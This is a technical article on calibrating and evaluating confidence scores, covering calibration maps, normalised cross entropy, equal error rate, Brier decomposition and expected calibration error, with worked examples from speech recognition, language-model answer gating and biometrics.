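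Whether isotonic regression helped depended on the measure. On the same tabular combinations, it lowered the Brier score slightly but raised the average cross-entropy loss (log loss) by 0.16. The margin of error was again about as large as the change, which would be expected if a few wrong outputs with probabilities of 0 or 1 caused most of the increase. The centred version, which smooths the steps, was better than the ordinary one by Brier score on tabular data but worse on the image networks.

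Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested 21 kinds of classifier on tabular problems with two classes. These are the average changes in log loss, and how often each map reduced it:

| Map | Average change in log loss | Share of cases improved |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% |

In Manokhin and Grønhaug's experiments, isotonic regression slightly increased the log loss on average, and some of the strongest classifiers were usually better without calibration. But they took the calibration set out of the training data, so training on fewer examples may explain part of these results. Calibrating a finished network with newly labelled outputs does not reduce its training data.

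*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* ranked the maps differently, with isotonic regression best on four of five models. It used a single dataset and mostly tree ensembles, and one of its two measures was a calibration error that can favour step-shaped maps. The result may well be right for those models, but it is weak evidence for neural networks.

The simplest maps work best when there are many classes. Berta and colleagues found that fitting a separate isotonic or histogram map for each of ImageNet's thousand classes made the predictions worse than leaving them uncalibrated. Temperature scaling improved them, and a variant that mixes the temperature-scaled output with the original probabilities and a uniform distribution did best.

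None of these comparisons includes speech recognisers or language models. Most also calibrate the probability of a particular class rather than the probability that the model's chosen output is correct. Berta and colleagues caution that the ranking could differ for the narrower task of calibrating only the chosen output's probability. The safest use of these results is to pick two or three candidates and compare them on labelled outputs not used for fitting.

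### Which map to try first

The sizes in the table are rough guides, not limits from any one study. They refer to the rarer outputs, usually the incorrect ones, because 10,000 labelled words with 50 errors contain little information about errors.

| Outputs of the rarer kind | Shape of the score densities | Must the map rise? | Try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens | Too few to tell | Yes | Temperature scaling if the whole output distribution is available, otherwise Platt scaling on logits |
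| Hundreds | Similar bell curves on the logit scale | Yes | Platt scaling on logits, or the closed form for a quick fit |
| Hundreds | Skewed or piled up at the ends of a 0-to-1 scale | Yes | Beta calibration |
| Thousands | Irregular | Yes, ties acceptable | Isotonic regression, with limits that exclude 0 and 1 |
| Thousands | Irregular | Yes, ties harmful | Centred isotonic regression, with the same limits |
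| Thousands | Irregular, with real dips in accuracy | No | The density formula, with a tuned width |
| Thousands | Any, but the calibration error must be measurable | No | Scaling-binning |

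## Measuring the result with normalised cross entropy

Choosing between calibration maps requires a measure of how good their probabilities are on held-out outputs. Speech researchers have used normalised cross entropy (NCE) for this since 1997. NCE is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the scores remove, compared with giving every output the base rate as its score. Perfect scores have an NCE of 1, the base rate alone has an NCE of 0, and there is no lower limit.

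### The formula

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs evaluations of speech recognisers, and NIST's *A Tutorial introduction to the ideas behind Normalized cross-entropy* builds the measure from entropy. Suppose a recogniser outputs $M$ words, of which $m$ are correct, so the base rate is $p=m/M$. Someone who knows only $p$ remains uncertain about which words are correct. In bits, the total uncertainty is

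$$H_{\max} = -m\log_2 p-(M-m)\log_2(1-p)$$

A bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Each word contributes one bit at a base rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 90%, and only 0.08 bits at 99%.

Each score then incurs a penalty. A correct word with score $c$ costs $-\log_2 c$ bits, and an incorrect one costs $-\log_2(1-c)$. A score of 0.5 costs one bit either way, and the cost grows without limit as the score of an incorrect word approaches 1. The total penalty $S$ is the cross entropy between the scores and the labels, and

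$$\text{NCE}=\frac{H_{\max}-S}{H_{\max}}=1-\frac{S}{H_{\max}}$$

The base of the logarithm cancels, so natural logarithms give the same NCE.

Take ten words, eight of them correct. The base rate is 0.8 and $H_{\max}$ is 7.22 bits. Here are three ways of scoring the words:

| Score of correct words | Score of incorrect words | Penalty for the eight correct | Penalty for the two incorrect | NCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
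| 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.22 bits | 1.47 bits | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.12 bits | 8.64 bits | −0.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.58 bits | 4.64 bits | 0 |

The first two sets of scores rank the words equally well, with every correct word above every incorrect one. The second has a negative NCE because its incorrect words score 0.95, each adding 4.3 bits to the total cross entropy. *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (2020) also notes that two confidence estimators can rank equally well and still differ in NCE.

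Scores with a negative NCE can therefore still be useful. Jia and Van hamme trained a recogniser on audiobooks and tested it on Common Voice, a collection of sentences recorded by volunteers. The NCE of its raw word scores was −0.485, but a randomly chosen correct word had a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one 79% of the time.

Zero is also a slightly hard baseline to match, because $p$ is calculated from the test words themselves and is not available to the recogniser in advance. A recogniser that assigned a confidence of 0.9 to all ten words in the example would score −0.09.

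### Origins in 1997

The usual reference for NCE is *Improved estimation, evaluation and applications of confidence measures for speech recognition* (Siu, Gish and Richardson, 1997), a conference paper from that September. Weintraub and colleagues had used the same formula in April, dividing the improvement in cross entropy by the cross entropy of the base rate alone. On their test words, the cross entropy was 0.693 with the base rate and 0.552 with their neural network, which gives an NCE of 0.20.

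Gillick and colleagues compared the average log-likelihood $L$ of their confidence model with $L_{\text{base}}$, the value for the base rate, but did not divide one by the other. The ratio gives the NCE directly, as $1-L/L_{\text{base}}$. Applied to their published results, it yields:

| Recordings | Recognised words that were correct | NCE |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin telephone calls | 39% | 0.15 |
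| Spanish telephone calls | 44% | 0.16 |
| English telephone calls | 66% | 0.17 |
| English newspaper text read aloud | 88% | 0.29 |

Dividing removes the advantage that the newspaper recordings had in the original figures, because always predicting the base rate would score 0 in every row. The newspaper recordings still score highest, but the base rate could account for part of the remaining difference.

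### Why true probabilities get the best result

A scoring rule is a formula that rates a stated probability once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected result, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse one. The log penalty is strictly proper. Suppose a word has a probability $q$ of being correct and the recogniser states $c$. The expected penalty, in natural logarithms, and its slope are

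$$f(c)=-q\ln c-(1-q)\ln(1-c),\qquad f'(c)=\frac{c-q}{c(1-c)}$$

The slope is negative below $q$ and positive above it, so the only minimum is at $c=q$. This holds for each word separately, so the true probabilities also minimise the expected total.

The models A and B from the discussion of raw scores show the effect. Model A's scores of 0.95 and 0.60 went with accuracies of 98% and 80%, and Model B's scores of 0.99 and 0.90 with 85% and 65%. In a large sample, the NCE values would be:

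| | Accuracy | NCE of raw scores | NCE of calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 89% | −0.01 | 0.14 |
| Model B | 75% | −0.40 | 0.05 |

The last column gives the highest NCE that any map applied to the same scores could achieve. A higher value would require scores that separate the model's correct outputs from its errors more clearly. Because NCE measures calibration and discrimination together, a low value does not show which is lacking.

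A second measure can help explain a change in NCE. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added heavy noise to recordings and transcribed them with Whisper. They trained a small network to find tokens with suspiciously high scores and lower those scores. NCE tripled from 0.064 to 0.192, while the equal error rate fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%. Most of the gain in NCE must therefore have come from calibration.

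Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, go further and argue that calibration error should not be used to choose between systems. If one system has a lower calibration error and another makes fewer mistakes, the two figures are not enough to decide which to use. They recommend comparing systems by the average of a proper scoring rule and keeping calibration error as a diagnostic for developers. Their argument concerns systems whose probabilities are used to make decisions on the same task, so it supports using NCE to compare maps on one set of outputs. They define normalised cross entropy as $S/H_{\max}$, without subtracting it from 1, so lower is better and a value above 1 is worse than always predicting the base rate.

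### Which decisions the log penalty weighs most

Proper scoring rules also have an interpretation in terms of decisions. Suppose an application accepts outputs that score above a threshold $t$, where accepting an incorrect output costs $t$ and rejecting a correct one costs $1-t$. With these costs, $t$ is the best threshold for a calibrated score. Adding up the costs over all thresholds, with a weight of $1/(t(1-t))$, gives the log penalty exactly:

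$$\text{incorrect: }\int_0^c \frac{t\,dt}{t(1-t)}=-\ln(1-c),\qquad \text{correct: }\int_c^1 \frac{(1-t)\,dt}{t(1-t)}=-\ln c$$

The weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 100 at 0.99, whereas squared error gives every threshold the same weight. NCE therefore depends heavily on errors that matter only to applications with very high or very low thresholds.

An application that uses one narrow range of thresholds can get worse while NCE improves. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Predictive Model Performance*, describe such a case at Microsoft's search engine Bing, where a model predicts whether a user will click on an advertisement. Their metric, relative information gain, has the same formula as NCE. One new model improved it by 19.5% on logged data, but in a live test advertisement clicks per page of results fell by 10%. The model overestimated click probability most for advertisements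 that few people click on, so more of those appeared on the page.

### A few extreme scores can decide the result

An incorrect word with a score of 0.9999999 adds $\log_2 10^7$, or about 23 bits, to the cross entropy. If one of the two incorrect words in the first set of scores had that score instead of 0.4, the NCE would drop from 0.63 to −2.49. The effect is smaller in longer transcripts. In a 1,000-word transcript with 900 words correct, $H_{\max}$ is 469 bits, so each such error lowers the NCE by 0.05.

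Normalised squared error, which Weintraub and colleagues also used, is a good check on NCE. It is the fraction by which the scores reduce the squared error obtained by giving every word the base rate. The same change to one word lowers it only from 0.75 to 0.23, because a word's squared error cannot exceed 1. If NCE is strongly negative but normalised squared error is positive, a few extreme scores are probably responsible.

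An incorrect word with a score of exactly 1 has an infinite penalty, so scoring programs have to limit the scores. According to NIST, its scoring tool SCLite replaces 0 with 0.0000001 and 1 with 0.9999999. Other programs may choose other limits, and the choice can dominate the result. If a recogniser gives all ten words in the example a score of 1, the NCE depends entirely on the limit:

| Replacement for a score of 1 | NCE |
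|---|---|
| 0.999 | −1.76 |
| 0.9999999 | −5.44 |
| 0.999999999999 | −10.04 |

The tutorial's rule changes only exact zeros and ones, so an incorrect word with a score of 0.999999999 adds 30 bits to the cross entropy, while one with a score of 1 adds only 23. Rounding such scores up to 1 would therefore improve the NCE. Building the limits into the calibration map is better, because the application then receives the same scores that the test measured.

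NCE can also expose faults in the data. Jia and Van hamme report a token NCE of −94 for raw scores on noisy speech, although the word scores from the same recogniser had an NCE of 0.25. With about 95% of the tokens correct, an NCE of −94 requires an average penalty of about 28 bits per correct token, which corresponds to scores of a few billionths. The average gap between score and accuracy, 95 percentage points, is consistent with scores this low. An error in extracting or converting the scores is far more likely than noise to explain nearly zero confidence in tokens that were nearly all correct.

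### Values from different models are not directly comparable

The normaliser $H_{\max}$ depends on the base rate, and dividing by it doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. Suppose three recognisers give only two scores, high and low. Each gives the high score to 90% of its correct words and 30% of its incorrect ones, so their scores separate right from wrong equally well. Each also has a perfect calibration map. They differ only in how many words they get right:

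| Words correct | Calibrated high and low scores | Uncertainty per word from the base rate | Penalty per word | NCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 and 0.125 | 1.000 bits | 0.704 bits | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.964 and 0.563 | 0.469 bits | 0.345 bits | 0.26 |
| 99% | 0.997 and 0.934 | 0.081 bits | 0.066 bits | 0.18 |

The least accurate recogniser has the highest NCE, even though it leaves its users with ten times as much uncertainty per word as the most accurate one.

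Published results can show the same reversal. The confidence network of Jia and Van hamme reached a word NCE of 0.356 on audiobooks, where the recogniser's word error rate was 4.6%. The same kind of network, retrained and tested on Common Voice, where the word error rate was 45.8%, reached 0.412. Yet its scores separated correct words from incorrect ones slightly less well, and the average gap between score and accuracy was 2.27 percentage points, compared with 0.35 on the audiobooks. The NCE was probably higher on Common Voice because the base-rate uncertainty was higher.

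NCE can fall as the base rate approaches 50%. Yi and colleagues found that the relative information gain of one click model fell as the click rate in the data rose, although clicks remained rare. They kept the same model throughout, so its probabilities may have fitted the changed data less well, whereas each recogniser in the example had its own calibration map. Using a fixed map can lower NCE considerably. If the recogniser with 50% of its words correct used the calibrated scores of the one with 90%, its NCE would be −0.20 instead of 0.30.

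In *Experiments in confidence scoring using Spanish CallHome data*, Vaver (1998) tested how NCE varies with recogniser performance. Gneiting and Raftery state generally that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of cases, because some cases may be easier to predict than others. Two recognisers fail this condition even on the same recordings, since each produces its own words and makes its own errors.

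The choice of items to score can also change NCE. Adding 1,000 tokens that are always correct and score 0.9999, such as predictable word endings, to 1,000 words from the recogniser that gets 90% correct raises the NCE from 0.26 to 0.40, although no word's score has changed. Jia and Van hamme reported that the raw scores on Common Voice had an NCE of −0.03 for tokens and −0.49 for words.

Using the wrong base rate can also inflate the result. The definition by Weintraub and colleagues sets the base rate to one minus the word error rate. If this gives 0.7 but the true base rate is 0.8, assigning every word a confidence of 0.8 yields an NCE of 0.05, although the scores contain no information about individual words.

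Replacing each model's base odds with a shared value puts the models on a common base rate. The average penalty for correct outputs is then weighted by that rate, and the average penalty for incorrect outputs by one minus that rate. At a shared rate of 50%, all three recognisers in the table have calibrated scores of 0.75 and 0.125, and an NCE of 0.30. The loss that van Leeuwen and Brümmer used for speaker recognition also gives the two kinds of trial equal weight. The adjustment assumes that the score densities do not change with the base rate, which may be false if the base rate changed because the recordings became harder.

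### Small biases in NCE itself

NCE is not strictly proper, although the log penalty is. Gneiting and Raftery point out that measures which rescale a loss so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1 are generally improper. This is because the normaliser depends on the outcomes. $H_{\max}$ is smaller when a sample contains fewer errors, so such samples count for more, and stating probabilities slightly higher than the true ones improves the expected NCE. If each of 100 words independently has an 80% chance of being correct, the constant score with the best expected NCE is about 0.805. With 10,000 words it is 0.80004, so the bias is negligible in most tests. The bias can matter for single sentences. NCE is also undefined for a sentence in which every word is correct, because $H_{\max}$ is then zero. Pooling the words of many sentences before computing NCE avoids both problems.

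Chance differences between samples are usually a larger concern. For the recogniser with 90% of its words correct, a test on 1,000 words gives an NCE with a standard error of about 0.04, assuming independent errors. The difference between an NCE of 0.26 and one of 0.30 could then easily be due to chance.

Two maps can be compared much more precisely when they are applied to the same words, because $H_{\max}$ is then identical and the difference in penalty can be computed for each word. Gillick and colleagues compared two versions of their confidence model this way. On English telephone calls, the geometric mean probability was 0.587 for one and 0.585 for the other. This small difference was statistically significant over 13,161 words, but the differences on the Spanish and Mandarin calls were not. Errors often come in runs, so resampling whole recordings gives a more realistic margin of error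 than treating each word as independent.

### What to report beside NCE

The base rate and the number of incorrect outputs are the most important figures to report with NCE, which is hard to interpret without them. The average penalty in bits shows how much uncertainty remains for the user, which NCE obscures when models differ in accuracy. A reader also needs to know which units the test scored, how it treated deletions, and what limits it placed on scores near 0 and 1.

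The formula belongs in the report too, because the same name can refer to different quantities. Huo and colleagues describe their negative log likelihood as the unnormalised form of NCE, but their values of 5.65 to 5.91 cannot be the average penalty per token, which is below one bit whenever NCE is positive. They may instead have measured how much probability Whisper gave to the right token out of its whole vocabulary.

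Comparing the NCE before and after calibration on the same held-out outputs shows how much a calibration map has improved the scores. The normalised squared error shows whether a few extreme scores explain the NCE result, and the equal error rate shows how well the scores separate correct from incorrect outputs.

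## What equal error rate shows and what it misses

The equal error rate (EER) is the miss rate at the threshold where it equals the false alarm rate. It measures how well scores separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. Halving every score would ruin a model's calibration without changing its EER, so a low EER is no evidence that outputs scored 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

### Finding the rate with a moving threshold

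Suppose a recogniser outputs twelve words:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Eight correct words | 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 |
| Four incorrect words | 0.50, 0.70, 0.85, 0.96 |

These are the two error rates as the threshold for accepting a word rises:

| Threshold | Correct words rejected | Miss rate | Incorrect words accepted | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 of 8 | 0% | 3 of 4 | 75% |
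| 0.65 | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| 0.82 | 2 of 8 | 25% | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| 0.87 | 2 of 8 | 25% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 0.91 | 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 1 of 4 | 25% |

The rates meet at a threshold of 0.87, so the EER is 25%. In real data, the rates change in steps and may never be equal. When they don't meet, programs usually interpolate between the two nearest thresholds. The precision of the EER depends on the number of examples of the rarer kind of output. With only 100 incorrect words, a false alarm rate of 25% has a standard error of more than four percentage points.

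At the EER threshold, the application is wrong on 25% of the correct words and 25% of the incorrect ones, so it is wrong on 25% of all words whatever the base rate. Another threshold may produce fewer errors. If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 minimises wrong decisions, so the error rate there cannot exceed the EER. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) gives this bound and adds that it does not hold without calibration. *t-EER* (2023), which extends the measure to pairs of security checks, suggests that EER remains popular because it does not depend on the class proportions and needs no data beyond the test set.

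### Why a rising map leaves it unchanged

Let $g$ be a strictly increasing calibration map. For any score $y$ and threshold $t$,

$$y>t \quad\text{exactly when}\quad g(y)>g(t)$$

A threshold of $g(t)$ on the calibrated scores therefore accepts the same outputs as a threshold of $t$ on the raw scores, so it has the same miss rate and false alarm rate. Conversely, for any threshold on the calibrated scores, some raw threshold divides the ordered outputs at the same point. Both sets of scores give the same pairs of rates, so they have the same EER.

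Platt scaling with a positive slope is strictly increasing, so it cannot change a model's EER, however much it improves the probabilities. It also doesn't change the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random correct output scores above a random incorrect one.

If the recogniser's scores were all halved, the EER would still be 25%, but the threshold would fall from 0.87 to about 0.44. An application that kept a threshold of 0.5 would reject all twelve words and be wrong about eight of them. The EER doesn't reflect this failure because, as *t-EER* points out, its threshold is chosen using the true labels of the test data. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (2021) looks at the error rate that users get. That rate can approach 100% when calibration is bad enough, even if the best possible threshold would give few errors.

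### Maps that change the order

A calibration map that decreases over any range of scores can change the EER. Suppose all of a recogniser's correct words score between 0.6 and 0.9, half of its errors score below 0.5, and the other half score 0.99 because they belong to a stock phrase it produces in silence. A threshold at the correct words' median score rejects half of them and accepts half of the errors, so the EER is 50%, the same as for random scores. Yet every error scores outside the range of the correct words, so a map that gives 0.99 a low probability brings the EER down to zero.

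*Anonymizing Speech* (2023) describes a less extreme case from speaker verification, in which same-speaker scores lay between two clusters of different-speaker scores. Calibration reduced the EER from 50% to 15%. Such a large drop suggests a real dip in accuracy at the highest scores, but a small drop may come from a calibration map that has fitted noise, so the EER needs to be checked on outputs that were not used to fit the map.

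The ties that isotonic regression and histogram binning create can also change the EER, because no threshold can separate tied outputs.

The density formula of Jeon and colleagues does not force the calibration map to be increasing, so it can change the EER too. They report an EER of 4.23% and a normalised cross entropy (NCE) of 0.621 for the recogniser's own word probabilities, and 3.42% and 0.868 for scores from a trained confidence network. This comparison shows the benefit of the network but not the effect of the calibration map, which they tested by combining recognisers.

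### Calibrating a speech engine from outside

*Calibration of Confidence Measures In Speech Recognition* (Yu, Li and Deng, 2011) measured both NCE and EER before and after calibration. It considered developers who receive words and confidence scores from a speech engine but have no access to its internals, so they can only process the scores afterwards. The paper compares three models for doing this: a maximum-entropy model, an ordinary neural network and a deep belief network, an early kind of deep network. For a yes-or-no outcome such as correctness, a maximum-entropy model amounts to logistic regression on a set of features.

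Calibration significantly raised normalized cross entropy (NCE) and lowered the equal error rate (EER) on a variety of tasks. A strictly increasing function of the engine's score alone could explain the improvement in NCE but not in EER, because it would leave the order of the scores unchanged. Yu and colleagues name the application's word distribution as another important input.

Information about the words can lower the EER because the same engine score can correspond to different probabilities of being correct for different words. Suppose "a" is correct 60% of the time when it scores 0.8, and "Philadelphia" is correct 95% of the time when it scores 0.7. The raw scores rank "a" higher, but a map that takes the word into account ranks "Philadelphia" higher. The order across words can change in this way even if the map for each word is strictly increasing.

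### Calibration loss

A developer who sees a poor NCE needs to know how much of the problem a new calibration map could fix. To find out, the developer can apply the best possible increasing map to the test scores and measure how much the average penalty falls. Brümmer and du Preez introduced a version of this measure for speaker verification in 2006. Ferrer and Ramos recommend the general form, which they call calibration loss, as a diagnostic during development.

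Isotonic regression supplies this map. Applied to the twelve words, it gives four levels:

| Raw scores | Words | Correct | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 to 0.85 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 to 0.96 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.97 to 0.99 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The total log penalty falls from 11.61 bits to 7.25, so the calibration loss is 4.37 bits, or 0.36 bits per word. The remaining 7.25 bits reflect the limited separation between correct and incorrect words, and no rising map could reduce them. NCE rises from −0.05 for the raw scores to 0.34 for the new ones, while the EER stays at 25%.

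Twelve words are too few for a reliable result. Fitting the map to the test labels makes it look better than it would on new outputs, which inflates the calibration loss. Even perfectly calibrated scores would usually show some loss, because the labels in a finite sample do not match the probabilities exactly. In their experiments, Ferrer and Ramos used a smooth map related to Platt scaling. Cross-validation with such a map gives a more realistic estimate of the gain from calibration, and a larger test set also helps.

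If a recogniser has a real dip in accuracy at high scores, isotonic regression does not correct the resulting error, which then looks like poor discrimination.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and label, allows a similar separation. Take a group of outputs that all have score $s$ and of which a share $a$ is correct. Their average squared error is

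$$a(1-s)^2+(1-a)s^2=(s-a)^2+a(1-a)$$

The first term on the right is the calibration error, which disappears when $s=a$. The second is the uncertainty left within the group. Averaged over all groups, it equals the uncertainty at the base rate $p$ minus the variation in accuracy between groups. If group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ outputs, the whole Brier score is

$$\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_b n_b(s_b-a_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_b n_b(a_b-p)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

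A low reliability term is good, despite its name. High resolution is also good, because it means the score sorts outputs into groups with different accuracies. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), earlier work called the reliability term validity, and many recent papers call it calibration loss. DeGroot and Fienberg showed in 1983 that a split of this kind exists for every proper scoring rule.

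For the models A and B from the discussion of raw scores, the groups are the two scores that each model gives:

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.098 | 0.110 |
| Model B | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.188 | 0.219 |

Calibration would reduce the reliability terms to zero and leave the other terms unchanged. A model's resolution cannot exceed its uncertainty, so comparing models with different accuracies requires dividing each model's resolution by its uncertainty. Model B has the higher resolution, but it is only 5% of B's uncertainty, compared with 8% for model A.

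Continuous scores have to be grouped into bins, which makes the split only approximate because scores vary within each bin. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* points out that a network loses information when it compresses its input into a single score, and that a calibration curve cannot reveal this loss. Low resolution may therefore mean that the model has no useful information about its own errors, or that this score leaves out information the model has, and the split cannot show which.

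### Expected calibration error and its bins

Most recent machine-learning papers report expected calibration error (ECE). It uses the same gaps between score and accuracy as the reliability term, but takes their absolute values instead of squaring them:

$$\text{ECE}=\frac1N\sum_b n_b\,|s_b-a_b|$$

where $s_b$ is now the average score in bin $b$. The ECE is in the same units as the scores, so a value of 0.07 means an average gap of seven percentage points. Giving every output the base rate makes it zero.

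The number of bins can change the result considerably, especially in small samples. These are the values for the twelve words, with scores on a boundary placed in the upper bin:

| Equal-width bins between 0 and 1 | ECE |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.31 |

In a wide bin, scores that are too high can cancel scores that are too low. Narrow bins contain few outputs, so their accuracy is noisy, and taking the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy makes that noise look like calibration error. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. It also reports that bins with equal numbers of outputs give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. The ECEsweep method uses the largest number of equally filled bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

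*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves a related result for the squared version of the error. The estimate's bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of outputs. The paper cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size. With a constant of 1, that would mean about 22 bins for 10,000 outputs.

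The effect of the choice of bins varies in practice. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of the language model GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, differed by about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The model's stated confidences were mostly 90, 95 or 100, so a small change in a bin boundary moved many answers at once. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found only small changes between 20 and 50 bins for most methods, and the ranking of methods stayed the same. Much of the difference is probably because segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, which gives far more scores to fill the bins. If a model uses only a few confidence values, giving each value its own bin avoids the boundary problem.

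*V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted curve of accuracy against score. For the absolute error, the curve only has to be on the correct side of each score. If $y_i$ is the label of output $i$ and $s_i$ its score, then in a large sample

$$\text{ECE}=\frac1N\sum_i d_i\,(y_i-s_i)$$

where $d_i$ is +1 if the true accuracy at that score is higher than the score and −1 if it is lower. Binning amounts to choosing one sign per bin from the same labels that it then measures, which makes the estimate too high on average when bins are small. Fitting the curve on separate outputs avoids this.

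Ferrer and Ramos see no advantage in ECE over calibration loss. Calibration loss directly measures how much calibration would reduce the penalty that matters to the application, which the size of an ECE does not show. ECE is still useful for comparison with published results if the number and type of bins are the same.

### Low calibration error without useful scores

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) give a clear example of how ECE can favour the wrong score. They wanted to accept a language model's reliable answers automatically and send the rest to a person. The model, Google's small open gemma-2-2b-it, answered 81% of 10,705 test questions correctly. Almost all the questions came from SQuAD, where each answer is a phrase in a given passage.

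The comparison covered five ways of scoring the same model's answers. In the first, the model added a probability to its answer. In the second, it graded the finished answer in a separate call. The third score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer. The fourth came from Laya, a separate model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question without writing any text. The fifth came from a small linear classifier, or head, trained on the model's final hidden state, a list of 2,304 numbers that the network computes after reading the question and answer.

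| Score | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after Platt scaling | Answers accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 62.1% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| Separate grading call | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
| Self-reported probability | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0% |

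The self-reported probability tied for the best ECE, and the trained head had the worst. But the self-reported probability took only eight different values in the test, most of them close to the base rate. It removed less than 8% of the uncertainty about correctness, and a threshold of 0.5 accepted 91% of the wrong answers. The trained head removed about 42% of the uncertainty, and Platt scaling reduced its ECE to 0.006 without changing its AUC of 0.88. No increasing function could improve the resolution of the self-reported probability.

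The head's scores were too low, partly because Alves and Vermeersch gave correct answers less weight during training. Grading was also more lenient in testing, because test questions often had several reference answers while training questions had only one each. When Alves and Vermeersch graded the test answers against a single reference, the head's reliability term fell from 0.07 to 0.03, so about half of the apparent calibration error came from the difference in grading.

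The last column of the table also shows a limitation that AUC shares with EER. The AUC was 0.88 for the trained head and 0.80 for token probabilities, a moderate difference, yet the head could accept four times as many answers at 95% accuracy. The number of answers that can be accepted at a strict accuracy target depends on how many errors are among the highest scores. AUC averages over all thresholds, and EER describes only one, which may be far from the threshold the application needs.

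A poor score can sometimes be improved without access to hidden states. Alves and Vermeersch got an AUC of only 0.64 when they averaged token probabilities over the model's whole output, including an explanation and formatting. Averaging over the answer alone raised the AUC to 0.80. Classifiers that read only the text of the passage, question and answer also reached 0.80, so they are an option for closed models.

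These results come from one two-billion-parameter model and mostly one type of question, so they do not show that self-reported confidence is always uninformative. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) tested 25 combinations of model and dataset and found that the stated confidences of strong models often ranked answers well despite having very few levels. Combining several signals increased the number of levels in 22 of the 25 cases but improved the ranking in only some. The paper calls the number of levels "resolution", which differs from resolution in the Brier score. A score with two levels can have high Brier resolution if nearly all answers at one level are correct and nearly all at the other are wrong.

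### Pooling outputs from several models

EER can test whether scores from different models are comparable if it is computed over all their outputs together. Suppose a second recogniser outputs twelve words with the same pattern of correct and incorrect words as the first, but each score is half as large. Both recognisers have an EER of 25%. Every word from the first scores at least 0.50, and every word from the second scores less than 0.50. When all 24 words are pooled, a single threshold between the two groups rejects 8 of the 16 correct words and accepts 4 of the 8 incorrect ones, so the pooled EER is 50%. Doubling the second recogniser's scores reduces it to 25%.

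Applying the same rising map to all outputs leaves EER unchanged. Using a separate rising map for each model preserves the order within each model but can change how outputs from different models rank against each other, so it can change the pooled EER. Separate maps for different words can lower a single recogniser's EER in the same way. In a large sample, ranking every output by its probability of being correct, given its model and score, gives the lowest possible pooled EER. Calibrating models A and B lowers their pooled EER from 38.2% to 34.6%, with equal numbers of outputs from each model and interpolation between thresholds.

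Biometric systems provide real examples, because they often fit a separate detector for each person. Monaco (2016), in *Robust Keystroke Biometric Anomaly Detection*, used typing rhythm to check whether people typing a name were who they claimed to be. The test covered 300 people with 20 typing samples each. These are the pooled EERs for a simple detector based on distance from a person's usual rhythm:

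| Scaling of each person's scores | Pooled EER |
|---|---|
| None | 21.20% |
| Lowest score set to 0, highest to 1 | 10.43% |
| Range set by the mean and standard deviation | 6.53% |

Rescaling the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1 left each person's EER unchanged, so the entire drop from 21.20% to 10.43% came from putting the detectors on a common scale. The other scaling method also cuts off extreme scores, which can change the order of one person's samples.

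Monaco's scaling used no labels, but it used all of a person's test scores, which a working system would not have in advance. It probably worked well because the base rates were similar, with 8 to 12 genuine samples for each person. Models with very different accuracies need calibration on labelled data, as standardising A and B showed.

Separate thresholds have a similar effect to separate maps. *Client-Specific Anomaly Detection for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2018) trained one classifier per user to detect photographs or videos held up to a face-recognition camera. Replacing the global threshold with one for each user cut the best system's EER by about 37%, to 5.10%.

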